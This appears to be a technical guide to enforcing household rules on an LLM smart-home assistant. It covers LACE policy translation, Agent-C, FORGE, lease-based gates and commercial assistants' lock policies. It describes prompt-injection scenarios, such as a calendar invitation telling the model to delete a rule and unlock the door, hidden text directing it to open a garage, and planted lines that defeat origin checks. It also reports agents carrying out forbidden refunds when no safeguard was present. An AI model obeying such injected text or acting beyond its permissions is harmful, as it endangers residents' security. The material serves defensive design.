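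| Model | Possible requests | Impossible requests | Possible, with examples | Impossible, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.4% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.3% | 0.0% | 59.7% | 21.7% |
| o3-mini (hosted) | 27.6% | 45.4% | 83.8% | 88.4% |

Worked examples helped all three models here, but they don't always help. In Hewitt's tests, adding two examples reduced Gemma 3 12B's average score from 87.5% to 77.8%. Further training on the task may be more dependable. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on their data, its success rate was above 80% for most types of request, but below 70% for requests that involved several devices and included at least one possible action.

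Scores for requests with several parts depend heavily on the measure used. On requests that mixed possible and impossible actions, o3-mini got everything right only 38.5% of the time, even with examples, but its F1 score, which gives partial credit, was 85.6%. If a resident asks the assistant to turn off a lamp and lock the door, and it only turns off the lamp, its F1 score is 67% but the door is still unlocked. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez reported high F1 scores on 250 of these mixed requests, but the models may have completed a smaller share of them correctly. The open models' scores in that study ranged from 37.7% for Gemma 2 27B to 88.6% for gpt-oss-120b, each with an optimised prompt. The researchers used a hosting service for the open models because their own machine ran out of memory.

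*SMH-Bench* gives a better idea of the errors that remain after a check like Hewitt's. Its simulator already rejects operations that a device doesn't support and values of the wrong type or outside the permitted range. A task also fails if the model changes a device that it should have left alone. The table shows results when models could look up device settings before acting:

| | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemini 3.1 Pro (hosted) |
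|---|---|---|---|
| Simple commands | 69.3% | 76.7% | 94.0% |
| Automations | 21.3% | 36.0% | 64.0% |
| All tasks | 56.5% | 64.3% | 85.2% |

Qwen3.5 9B failed more than a third of the tasks even with those checks. Its results on automations are another reason to have an adult review any automation a local model writes.

Models also did worse on the benchmark in homes with more devices, but the size of the effect is unclear. Gemini's reported success rate without device lookups is 95.3% in simple homes and 83.8% in complex ones, yet its reported average for all homes is 83.5%. Because that average is lower than both rates, it probably covers a different set of tasks.

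### Small models made for calling tools

Specialised models can be much smaller. Google's *FunctionGemma* (2025) describes the 270-million-parameter model as suitable for a defined set of actions, such as those in a smart home. Further training raised its accuracy from 58% to 85% on a test of phone actions, such as creating a calendar event or turning on the flashlight. *FunctionGemma* reports this as a 47% improvement, which is relative to the starting score. At 85%, the model would still get 3 commands in 20 wrong, and Google's figures don't show how many of those errors would be valid commands for the wrong device.

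Google also suggests letting FunctionGemma handle common commands and send harder ones to a larger model. In a home, the same gate would have to check calls from both models.

Apple similarly divides work between the device and the cloud. Owen (2026), in *Apple's Third-Generation Foundation Models*, reports that Apple's largest on-device model has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion per prompt. Apple lists agentic tool use, in which a model works through a task by calling tools, as a use for its most capable cloud model. An assistant built on these models might therefore handle "turn on the hall light" on the phone but send a request with several steps to a server.

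A phone's model can also change without the household choosing a new one. In February 2026, Apple told developers that an updated on-device model was better at following instructions and calling tools. The model changes when a person updates the operating system, so Apple advised developers to test their prompts with the new model. The gate's range for Rule B stays the same after an update, but the new model may make different mistakes within that range.

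## LACE: turning household rules in ordinary language into enforceable policy

The Sheffield gatekeeper uses a file in which someone has listed every device and the values it accepts. Residents rarely think about rules in that form. They write sentences such as "Guests may operate lights but not locks or heating", which a person or program must turn into exact conditions before a gate can check them.

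A mistranslated rule is hard to notice because the gate enforces it just as it would a correct one. *Say What You Mean* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a parent who believes the smart lock refuses guests after 22:00. The stored rule stops applying at midnight, so a guest can get in at 2:00 and no error appears. The paper's system, LACE, translates rules with a language model and then checks the result.

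### From a sentence to a stored policy

LACE prompts the model to describe each rule in five fields: subject (who is asking), resource (which device), action, effect (allowed or denied) and conditions. In one example, the rule that children may watch television only from 18:00 to 20:00 at weekends becomes a policy that allows children to watch television, with conditions for the start time, end time and day.

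The policy drops the word "only", so it permits television on weekend evenings but forbids nothing at other times. It therefore works only if the gate refuses everything that no policy allows. *Brain API* (2026) warns that software that allows everything by default would reverse the intended meaning of such policies.

LACE next translates the policy back into an English sentence, and a model specialised for judging whether one text implies another compares that sentence with the original rule. An ordinary similarity score could miss the contradiction between "guests are allowed" and "guests are not allowed" because they share almost all their words.

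Finally, a solver compares the policies with each other. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. LACE looks for three kinds of problem:

| Problem | Meaning | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect conflict | one policy allows what another denies, and both can apply at once | guests may not change the heating; Grandma, a guest, may |
| Redundancy | one policy already covers everything in another | guests may operate all lights; guests may operate the hall light |
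| Inconsistency | two policies have the same effect, but their conditions can never hold together | adults may unlock from 06:00 to 12:00; adults may unlock from 13:00 to 22:00 |

The last of these is often harmless, as it is here. The solver also needs background knowledge. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a policy about "multimedia devices" conflicts with one about the television, but the solver can detect the conflict only if it has been given the fact that a television is a multimedia device. Some of LACE's policies, such as one requiring approval for "significant" temperature changes, contain conditions that no solver can evaluate.

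Rule A shows how an error could get past all these checks. The conditions in the television example must all hold for the policy to apply. Written the same way, the hours in Rule A would be:

```
"conditions": ["time >= 22:00", "time <= 06:00"]
```

No time of day is both after 22:00 and before 06:00, so the rule would never apply. The sentence that LACE writes back would still include both times and could easily pass the language check. The solver wouldn't report a conflict with a policy that lets adults unlock the door, because it looks for a moment when both policies apply. A household system should therefore also use the solver to check whether each rule can ever apply.

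### From a request to a decision

When someone makes a request, LACE searches its stored policies for the ones closest in meaning. Cheng and colleagues tried four models for this search. The best two found the right policies 86% of the time, and the worst did so 70% of the time. A household with four rules can avoid these search errors by checking all four for every request.

LACE uses ordinary code to decide simple requests, such as a guest asking to open the front door after 22:00. It passes harder ones to a language model, such as a child asking to watch television when the rule allows it only after homework. The prompt instructs the model to identify the person, check each policy, interpret vague conditions, decide, and then review its own answer.

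Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used program for evaluating policies, then checks the decision against the same rules written in Rego, OPA's own language. If the decision doesn't match OPA's result, LACE rejects it or has the model try again.

OPA could decide without the model if a parent has recorded that the homework is finished, but it has no independent way to check if the model inferred this from a conversation. Cheng and colleagues give no figure for how many wrong decisions OPA caught.

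### What the 100% and the 88% measure

Cheng and colleagues tested the translation on 500 policies, 300 from an existing dataset and 200 written by language models. Four models (Qwen-plus, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.0) translated between 96% and 99% of them correctly. After LACE's checks and corrections, all four reached 100%. The policies written by language models are probably tidier than what a resident would type, so the task may have been easier than it would be in a home.

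The second test used 1,000 access requests that people had labelled "allow" or "deny". Here the models had to apply policies to a particular situation:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy when LACE also finds the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 74% | 85% | 0.79 | 86% |
| Qwen-plus | 86% | 66% | 92% | 0.77 | 74% |
| Qwen-turbo | 86% | 68% | 84% | 0.75 | 77% |
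| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 49% | 81% | 0.61 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 39% | 75% | 0.51 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59% | 59% | 29% | 0.39 | 57% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. F1 concentrates on one of the two answers and combines precision with recall. If that answer is "allow", the calculation for DeepSeek-V3 is:

```
precision = correct "allow" decisions / all "allow" decisions = 0.74
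recall    = correct "allow" decisions / all requests that deserved "allow" = 0.85
F1        = 2 × 0.74 × 0.85 / (0.74 + 0.85) = 0.79
```

Cheng and colleagues don't state whether their figures measure "allow" or "deny" answers. DeepSeek-V3's figures imply that the measured answer was correct for about 270 of the 1,000 requests. If that answer was "allow", the model would have wrongly allowed about 80 requests and wrongly refused about 40; if it was "deny", the two numbers swap. A program that always gave the opposite answer would score about 73% without reading any policy. GPT-3.5 scored lower than that, and Llama scored no higher. Gemini's figures imply a different mix of requests, so its results may not be comparable.

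The 100% is therefore for translation, which happens once, when an adult has time to read the result, while the 88% is for decisions the system makes as someone waits at the door. Some of those decisions were wrong even though the policies were correct. For Rules A to D, a household should use the translation and let ordinary code make every decision.

These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

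### What later work has found

Later studies suggest that 100% is hard to achieve on real documents. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, tested 714 sentences from the requirements of systems such as a health-record database. A 27-billion-parameter model filled in a fixed template, and ordinary code turned the completed template into a policy. The result was faithful to 95.7% of the sentences.

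LACE also translates each rule back into English and has a model compare the result with the original. This check sent 10.5% of sentences to a person for review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. Everything ran on a local server with two consumer graphics cards and took under two seconds per sentence.

Habib and colleagues also found that a correct translation can lose its conditions when it reaches the software that enforces it. Their policy engine couldn't check conditions, so a direct export would have granted 98 of 715 permissions at all times. A permission to unlock the door in the daytime would also work at midnight. They recommend leaving such permissions out of the engine, so that it refuses them, and having the application check them separately.

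Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, translated sentences into Rego, the language OPA uses. Their staged system produced a policy that passed every test for 50.3% of 372 statements, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model. Much of the gap came from statements for which the single prompt produced no policy. On the 77 statements that both translated, the staged system scored 90.9% and the single prompt 74.0%.

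The reported mistakes would worry a household more than a missing policy would, because the faulty code runs without an error message. The single prompt often translated a prohibition as "deny unless something allows it" and left out the prohibition itself. It got only three of eight prohibitions right, while the staged system got seven. If Rule D lost its prohibition in this way, any broader permission to use the heating would also apply to guests. Models also made rules cover too many people, for example every nurse instead of the nurse assigned to a patient. *Reparo* (2026) points out that software for checking whether a policy is valid can't establish that the policy captures the intended behaviour.

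*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) has a person or a second model approve the meaning of each requirement before any policy is written. The final policies matched independent reference policies in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote them directly. If the text doesn't make clear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system requests clarification. Rule D needs this clarification because it mentions lights, locks and heating but not blinds.

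### Rule D in five fields

In LACE's format, Rule D becomes two policies, since one sentence contains both a permission and a prohibition:

```
{"subject": ["guests"], "resource": ["lights"],
 "action": ["operate"], "effect": "allowed", "conditions": []}

{"subject": ["guests"], "resource": ["locks", "heating"],
 "action": ["operate"], "effect": "denied", "conditions": []}
```

This is a faithful translation, but a gate still couldn't apply it. The household has to make several choices that the sentence leaves open:

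| Field | Open question | A workable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who is a guest? | anyone the hub hasn't identified as one of the three residents |
| Resource | Is a lamp on a smart plug a light? | only if an adult has added that plug to a list of lights |
| Action | Does "operate" include setting schedules? | no, only on, off, brightness and colour |
| Effect | What about blinds and other devices? | deny anything not on the list |
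| Conditions | Does the rule change in a fire? | no |

Defining guests as everyone else is safer than listing them by name, because the prohibition wouldn't apply to a stranger who wasn't on the list.

Smart plugs are a problem because a hub usually treats a plug as a switch, whatever is plugged into it. One policy that LACE generated lets guests operate smart plugs during hours the homeowner has approved. In the example household, a guest could use that permission to turn on a portable heater, which Rule D is meant to prevent. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes a plug that cuts the power to a security camera. An adult should therefore approve plugs individually, and remove a plug from the approved list when its lamp is moved elsewhere.

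During a fire, Rule D would block a guest's request to unlock the front door, and after 22:00 Rule A would block everyone's. LACE's prompt uses "emergency" as an example of a vague condition for the model to interpret, but if the rules made an exception for emergencies, anyone who convinced the model that there was a fire could open the door. A smoke alarm is better evidence, although burnt toast could set it off too. As long as people inside can open the door by hand, neither rule needs an exception. If the adults want the door to unlock for firefighters, the alarm can unlock it without involving the model.

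### When two rules disagree

Suppose an adult adds a rule: "Grandma may change the heating while she's staying with us." Grandma is a guest, so Rule D forbids what the new rule allows. LACE's solver would report an effect conflict, and the household would have to decide which rule takes priority.

One common answer is "deny wins", which already makes Rule A prevail over Rule C at 23:15. Another is "most specific wins", where a narrower rule overrides one that covers all the same requests and more.

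| Request | Rules that apply | Deny wins | Most specific wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandma asks for 21 °C | D denies, new rule allows | deny | allow, because the new rule covers only one guest |
| Another guest asks for 21 °C | D denies | deny | deny |
| Grandma asks for 26 °C | B and D deny, new rule allows | deny | no clear answer |

The last request has no clear answer because neither rule is narrower in every respect. The new rule covers one person at any temperature, while Rule B covers everyone, but only at temperatures outside 16 to 23 °C.

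"Most specific wins" does what the adult wanted for an ordinary request, but it makes prohibitions easy to undermine. Someone could add "Sam may unlock the front door at 23:00", which is narrower than Rule A and so would override it. Under "deny wins", adding a permission can never weaken a prohibition. Cedar, the policy language Vatsa and colleagues used, works this way.

The drawback is that an adult has to edit Rule D to say "Guests other than Grandma may not change the heating." In Wessner, Meuser and colleagues' *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), a similar exception lets one outside collaborator use a server that a department has closed to outsiders. With the exception in Rule D, Grandma can set 21 °C, but Rule B still stops her from setting 26 °C. This combination suits a household best, provided the system shows an adult the conflict when someone adds the new rule, instead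 of silently blocking Grandma's changes.

Some conflicts don't appear in the rules' wording. In an example from Marghalani and colleagues, a robot vacuum sets off a motion sensor in the hallway. One automation treats the motion as a sign that someone is home, and another then unlocks the front door. The automations name different devices, so LACE's comparison would find no overlap. Marghalani and colleagues gave a model a map of how devices affect each other. On 203 automations in 70 apartments, this raised the model's F1 score for finding conflicts from 0.59 to 0.79, and adding worked examples raised it to 0.95.

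### What people in shared homes want

He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, surveyed 425 people in the United States. Each considered one of 22 functions, such as turning on lights or viewing a lock's log, and decided whether various people should be allowed to use it always, sometimes or never. On average, 93.5% would always allow a spouse, 18.1% a visiting relative, 10.3% a babysitter, 8.3% an eight-year-old and 0.7% a neighbour.

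Answers varied between functions of the same device, which supports rules about actions instead of whole devices. For example, respondents would let more people answer the door through a smart lock than delete its log. He et al. suggest default rules that mostly agree with Rule D. Anyone at home may adjust the lights, and visitors may not control locks. Unlike Rule D, the defaults would let babysitters adjust the temperature. Since Rule B already limits the heating, the example household could allow this at little risk.

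Respondents mostly wanted to supervise an eight-year-old but trusted a 16-year-old with much more. The twelve-year-old is currently allowed to change the heating at any hour, and a compromise would be to allow this only when an adult is at home.

People may want fewer restrictions in practice than they say in a survey. In Zeng and Roesner's *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (2019), seven households spent about a month using an app that could restrict devices by person, role and location. Most tried the restrictions for a few days and then chose the least strict setting. Only one household, a group of roommates, kept any restrictions. They reserved each bedroom's lights for its occupant, and nobody tried to break the rule.

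Participants said they trusted each other, and that being able to turn off a forgotten light remotely mattered more than preventing misuse. Complexity also discouraged them. One mother wanted her nanny to control devices only while in the house, but never got round to adding the nanny to the app.

The participants were volunteers who got along, and many of their devices were lights, so the study is weak evidence about locks. Together, the two studies support having a few strict rules for risky devices and none for lamps. A household may not maintain more than about four rules.

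### Who may change the rules

In Zeng and Roesner's app, only administrators could change rules or add users. One participant gave her husband the same rights as a child after he accidentally paired some devices several times. Both may have been happy with this, but it shows how easily one adult can take control from another. Zeng and Roesner acknowledge that their design wouldn't protect someone from an abusive administrator.

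The example household could let either adult add a restriction on guests, but require both to agree before loosening a rule or reducing either adult's access. This prevents one adult from locking the other out of the system. But either adult could also block a reasonable change by refusing to agree, so no arrangement of permissions fully solves the problem.

A tenant needs authority of their own. The design by Wessner and colleagues requires both groups to agree to any access between them, and each group controls its own rules. In a home, a similar design would let a lodger control the rules for the lights and heating in their room, while the adults would control the front door. A landlord who lives elsewhere should have no standing access to any of these. Zeng and Roesner cite earlier research in which residents didn't know that a camera was sending notifications to their landlord.

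A former partner is a greater risk because the system may still treat them as a resident. Under Rule C, their phone would still count as an adult's phone, so they could approve an unlock from another city. When an adult moves out, someone has to:

- remove the person's account and revoke any access tokens it created
- remove their phone from the list for Rule C
- delete their voice sample, so that the hub treats them as a guest
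- change the lock's codes and remove their apps from its access control list
- check for automations that they left behind

If the former partner was the only administrator, the remaining adult may have to reset the hub and set up the rules again. The reset should require physical access to the hub, so the household needs to keep it where guests can't easily reach it.

### Why the assistant can't have that authority

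An assistant that can edit the rules can bypass any of them by first changing or deleting it. Suppose a calendar invitation contains instructions for the model to delete Rule A and then unlock the door. If the deletion succeeds, the gate allows the door to be unlocked at midnight as long as an adult confirms it, because no remaining rule forbids it.

The model can still help write rules. In Zhang, Peng and colleagues' *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes rules, a solver tests them and an administrator reviews them. The system then freezes the approved rules so that the model that carries out tasks can't change them. In the example household, the assistant could draft a rule from a spoken sentence, but an adult would have to approve the final wording on a phone.

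The adult should see more than the original sentence, which may hide the ambiguity that caused a mistake. *Sketch-Based Access Control* (Monteiro and Das, 2026) describes a tool that points out vague wording and shows how the rules would treat concrete situations, such as a guest trying to use a camera at 23:00. The 14 people who tested it found gaps they hadn't anticipated. For Rule D, the phone might show "Babysitter asks for 21 °C: refused", and an adult who had meant to allow this could correct the rule before it took effect.

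The assistant must also be unable to change the information the rules rely on. If it adds Sam's voice to the list of residents, Rule D no longer applies to Sam. If it puts the heater's plug on the list of lights, every guest can turn on the heater. The household should therefore keep the lists its rules use where the assistant's tools can't edit them.

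## Agent-C: rules that depend on what happened before

Each of LACE's policies describes a single request, but some rules also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose an adult confirms once at 18:31, and the model proposes unlocking the front door at 18:32 and again twenty seconds later. The two calls have the same name and arguments, and both fall within two minutes of the confirmation, but the gate should run the first and hold the second. The gate needs the trace, the ordered record of the session's tool calls and results, to tell them apart.

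| Wording | Household example | What the gate has to look up |
|---|---|---|
| only after | unlock the front door only after an adult confirms | whether a matching confirmation came earlier |
| at most once | boost the heating at most once an evening | how many boosts have already run |
| not until | don't start the vacuum until someone has shut the front door | whether the door has closed since it last opened |

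*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks such rules before each call runs.

### The rule language

Agent-C has five basic kinds of rule:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall | every call to a tool must meet a condition |
| Exists | the session must include a certain call |
| Before | one call requires another call earlier |
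| After | one call requires another call later |
| Seq | two calls must both happen, in a given order |

Rule writers can join these with "and", "or" and "not". Putting "not" in front of Seq forbids a sequence, such as one heating boost followed by another, which gives "at most once". A simple version of Rule C would use Before:

```
before(
  unlock(door=d1), True,
  confirmed(door=d2), d1 == d2
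)
```

The first line names the restricted call, and "True" means the rule always applies to it. The second line names the call that must come earlier and requires both calls to be for the same door. A rule can also refer to the results of earlier calls, or to functions that read a tool's current state. In the retail tests, one such function checked whether an order belonged to the customer who had identified themselves.

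### How Agent-C tests a proposed call

Each entry in the trace contains a tool's name, its arguments, the relevant state just before the call, and the result. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C:

1. reads any current state that the rules refer to
2. adds the proposed call to the end of the trace
3. translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas
4. uses a solver to find out whether any continuation of the session could still satisfy every rule

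If a continuation exists, the call runs. The fourth step matters for After rules, such as one requiring the assistant to lock the front door again after unlocking it. The unlock call passes because a lock call could still follow. If the model then ends the session without locking the door, Agent-C records that the session ended in error, but the door stays unlocked. A lock that relocks itself after a few minutes would be more dependable.

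*Sapien* (2026) instead describes a policy as a set of permitted sequences, and a call runs only if the session so far, plus that call, matches the beginning of one. This suits a front door, where few sequences are acceptable, better than lights, which residents switch on and off in any order.

### What happens when a call fails

Agent-C discards the failed call and makes the model write another. With an open model, it can return to the start of the call and generate again from there, with a penalty that discourages the same mistake. Companies that host models usually don't expose the probabilities this requires, so for a hosted model Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again.

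When Agent-C went back instead of repeating the prompt, Qwen3 8B generated fewer tokens (pieces of text) on retail tasks, an average of 359 per step compared with 600. It also completed more tasks, 42.1% compared with 36.5%. A home hub that runs an open model could use this method.

If every attempt fails, Agent-C inserts a call to a tool named `emit_error`, which only adds the possible reasons for the failure to the model's next prompt. Unlike JevAct, Agent-C never runs an unchecked call when attempts run out. But the limit on attempts applies to each step separately, so the model can try again at the next step.

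More specific feedback may help. In *MENTOR* (2026), a blocked call returns advice that either names the earlier call that was missing or supplies corrected arguments. For Rule C, the advice would name the tool that sends a request to an adult's phone. Supplying corrected arguments is riskier, for the same reason that trimming a misheard temperature is risky.

How often an agent recovers from a refusal depends on whether it has a permitted way to finish the task. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested a monitor called FORGE that returns the reason for each refusal. In customer service tests, agents still succeeded in 52 of the 68 airline runs and 108 of the 131 retail runs in which FORGE blocked something. In a separate test of defences against prompt injection, agents succeeded in only 36 of the 151 attack-free runs that included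 a refusal. Unlocking the door under Rule C is more like the customer service runs, since an adult can supply what is missing.

### Compliance, task success and delay

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They compared it with no safeguard and with two other systems: AgentSpec, which checks calls against written triggers and conditions, and DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model that judges whether the agent is following a policy. These are the results for Qwen3 8B, the smallest agent in the study and the closest to what a home hub could run:

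| Safeguard | Retail: followed policy | Retail: completed task within policy | Airline: followed policy | Airline: completed task within policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 11.3% | 34.7% | 12.0% |
| DynaGuard | 69.2% | 7.2% | 65.8% | 16.8% |
| AgentSpec | 85.8% | 29.4% | 65.3% | 26.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 42.1% | 100% | 39.3% |

Agent-C also reached 100% compliance with Qwen3 14B and 32B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. A system that refuses every call its rules forbid should reach full compliance, so task completion is better evidence that the method is useful. Every model completed more tasks with Agent-C than with no safeguard, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail. In one case, AgentSpec completed slightly more tasks than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8% of airline tasks with Qwen3 32B), but it broke the policy in about a fifth of all tasks.

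The researchers also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wanted something forbidden, such as a refund to the wrong account. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29.4% of the retail tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in either set.

The delay for one spoken command is harder to judge, because the reported times cover whole conversations on a server with four data-centre graphics cards. With Qwen3 32B, the average ordinary task took 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec, 494 with DynaGuard and 333 with no safeguard. The paper describes the 44% increase over no safeguard as acceptable, but with Qwen3 8B the average time for a retail task more than doubled, from 149 to 331 seconds. Some of the extra time probably comes from steps that the unrestricted agent skipped, such as identifying the customer.

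Checking the history doesn't have to be slow. FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor with 32 agents running at once.

### Rule C in plain logic

In the Agent-C tests, the model recorded the customer's approval itself, by calling a tool named `action_confirmed` with the action and the order number. A model that misread the conversation could therefore record an approval the customer never gave. The approval also never expired, because Before requires only one matching call at any earlier point.

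FORGE's airline rules were looser still, because they accepted a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation without tying it to a particular reservation. The retail rules could tie a confirmation to an order.

Rule C needs a record that comes from the phone, expires, and works once. The rule as the adults wrote it doesn't mention single use, but a confirmation is approval of one specific action. Written out in full:

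```
The assistant may unlock the front door at time t only if
there is a confirmation c such that:
  c came from an adult's registered phone, and
  c approves unlocking the front door, and
  t is between 0 and 120 seconds after c, and
  no earlier unlock has used c.
```

The first two conditions fit Agent-C's Before rule. The third needs a function that reads a clock, because Agent-C tracks the order of events but not their times. For the fourth, each unlock call could include the number of the confirmation it relies on, and the rules could forbid two unlocks with the same number.

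FORGE also has no built-in way to represent time. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic that does, so a rule can directly specify that an approval counts only if it is recent and concerns the same object.

### Rule C as a state machine

One door needs only a small state machine, which is a program that is always in one of a few states and changes state when particular events occur. *VIGIL* (2026) cites the computer scientist Fred Schneider's result that the rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run are the safety rules that a machine of this general kind can recognise. Rule C is one of these, because each violation happens at a definite moment, when the gate can still stop the call. A monitor can't enforce a rule that the door must eventually lock again, because blocking calls can't lock a door.

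Each door has its own machine, which starts in the Idle state:

| State | Event | What the gate does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | the model proposes unlocking the door | holds the call and sends a numbered request to the adults' phones | Asked |
| Asked | an adult confirms that request | starts a two-minute timer | Ready |
| Asked | an adult declines, or two minutes pass | refuses the call | Idle |
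| Ready | the lock responds and all other rules still pass | marks the confirmation as used, then sends the unlock command | Idle |
| Ready | the timer runs out | drops the call | Idle |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. The gate marks the confirmation as used before it sends the command, because a crash between the two steps could otherwise leave an open door and a confirmation that still works. After a restart, the machine returns to Idle and an adult has to confirm again.

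The table below shows the machine's results on four traces. In the last trace, the household has extended Rule C to the garage. The right-hand column shows the result under the simple Before rule, which requires only an earlier confirmation for the same door.

| Trace | Events | Result with the state machine | Result with the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18:30 proposal; 18:31 confirmation; the lock responds at once | unlocks | unlocks |
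| Expired | 18:30 proposal; 18:31 confirmation; the lock is out of contact until 18:34 | stays locked, because the machine returned to Idle at 18:33 | unlocks |
| Reused | the valid trace, then a second proposal at 18:32 | stays locked while the gate sends a new request | unlocks |
| Wrong door | 18:30 proposals for the front door and garage; at 18:31 an adult confirms only the garage | front door stays locked, and its request lapses at 18:32 | front door stays locked |

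If both adults confirm the same request, the written logic counts two confirmations and would permit a second unlock. The machine ignores the second confirmation because the first has already moved it out of the Asked state.

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working smart-home prototype that uses permissions much like these. Each command needs a short-lived "lease" that names the device, the permitted operation, an expiry time and the version of the home's recorded state. The software next to the device rejects a command if any of these doesn't match. In the tests, it rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases, with no false rejections. Checking a lease almost always took less than 0.01 milliseconds.

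Ten rejections is a small sample, and Zhan and colleagues didn't test deliberate attempts to replay an old command. More importantly for Rule C, an AI agent issues the leases in their system. The household could keep the lease format but have ordinary code issue a lease only after an adult's tap.

### Tracking where information came from

For the calendar attack, the relevant history is instead whether an instruction came from the resident or from text that the assistant had read. Requiring confirmation for every action after outside text arrives is safe but tiresome. FORGE can be more selective because it records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, linking each item to any later item that it may have influenced. Rules can then follow those links backwards from a proposed call.

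Everything the model writes after reading the calendar may depend on the calendar, so checking only the links would flag every later call. Palumbo and colleagues therefore also check the details of each call. One rule requires the call's target to come from a trusted source, such as the user's request or a list that the system's owner maintains. Another requires the user to have requested that kind of action.

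Suppose a resident in the example household says, "Read me today's appointments and unlock the front door," and one invitation contains hidden text telling the model to open the garage. The gate passes the front door call on to Rule C because the resident mentioned that door, but denies the garage call because only the invitation mentioned the garage. If the resident had asked for the appointments and whether the front door was locked, the second rule would block an unlock, because the resident named the door but didn't ask to unlock it.

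Palumbo and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which emails, web pages and other tool results contain hidden instructions. All three setups below also repeated the user's request in the prompt:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Block important actions after outside text | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
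| Check the origin of each target and action | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Checking details nearly doubled the number of completed tasks compared with the blanket rule, with almost the same security. It still lowered task completion by about 21 percentage points when there was no attack. A home would have false blocks too. For example, "Let Sam in" doesn't name the front door, so the gate might block the request after the assistant had read the calendar. An adult could prevent this by recording, in a list the model can't edit, that "let someone in" means the front door.

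Origin records can be wrong too. If the microphone picks up a television, the graph may store its words as the resident's. Outsiders can also write text that imitates a trusted source. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line defeated a simple origin check in 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each value to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack in their tests.

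### What the trace leaves out

FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and its record describes events accurately. Agent-C similarly assumes that nothing else changes the state of its tools. This is reasonable for a simulated shop, but in a home people use wall switches, phone apps and door handles, and automations run by themselves.

A household rule might forbid the vacuum from starting until someone has shut the front door. If the trace contains only the assistant's own calls, it won't include a resident closing the door by hand, so the vacuum never starts. Reading a door sensor solves that problem. A limit of one heating boost an evening is harder to enforce, because the current temperature doesn't show how many boosts have already run. The hub would also have to record boosts made from the thermostat's dial and the phone app, and keep the count after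 the session ends.

Rule C is easier because it restricts only the assistant. The trace must include the adults' taps and every unlock the assistant causes, including through automations, but it can leave out unlocks by a resident using a key.

Kekatos and colleagues replayed existing AgentDojo runs through rules that required approval before risky actions such as payments. The runs contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action, including some in 36 of 123 harmless runs. A hub that failed to record confirmation taps would likewise treat every unlock as unconfirmed.

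Clocks and sensors can also be wrong, and taps can arrive late. The hub should time the two minutes by counting elapsed seconds. If it compares clock times, a correction that sets the clock back ten minutes turns a two-minute permission into a twelve-minute one. If an adult taps at 18:31 but the phone has no signal until 18:40, the machine ignores the tap because the request has lapsed. A shorter delay could extend the limit by up to two minutes, unless the hub starts counting when it sends the request. If a jammed lock reports that it has turned, a rule that depends on a locked door will pass while the door is open.

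Even a complete and accurate trace shows only that an adult tapped "confirm". The machine moves to Ready whether the adult read the request or tapped to clear the screen. An adult who means to let Sam in for a moment may not realise that the door will stay unlocked until somebody locks it.

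## Door locks in commercial assistants: refusal, PINs and confirmation

Rule C assumes that an assistant may unlock a door once an adult has approved it. But some commercial assistants refuse to unlock doors at all, and others require a spoken PIN or an unlocked phone.

### What each assistant allows

Google's Gemini app has refused to operate door locks since it first gained control of home devices. Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, quoted Google's list of restricted devices: "gates, cameras, locks, doors, and garage doors". For these, the app instead gave the user a link to the Google Home app.

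In 2025, ElPell complained in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* that they could no longer open a garage door from a watch while cycling. A Google community specialist replied that Gemini blocks actions that could compromise home security, and suggested going back to Google Assistant, which still supported those actions. In April 2026, Google still did not let users unlock doors through the Gemini app or use it for any security action that needs a PIN.

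Gemini for Home, the assistant on Google's speakers and displays, is a separate product, and how it handles door locks is less clear. In June 2026 the lock maker Nuki told customers that they could no longer lock or unlock doors by voice through Google Home, because of the switch to Gemini and its limitation on PINs. Google announced no change to this in its release notes up to 8 June. The August version of Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* doesn't mention unlocking.

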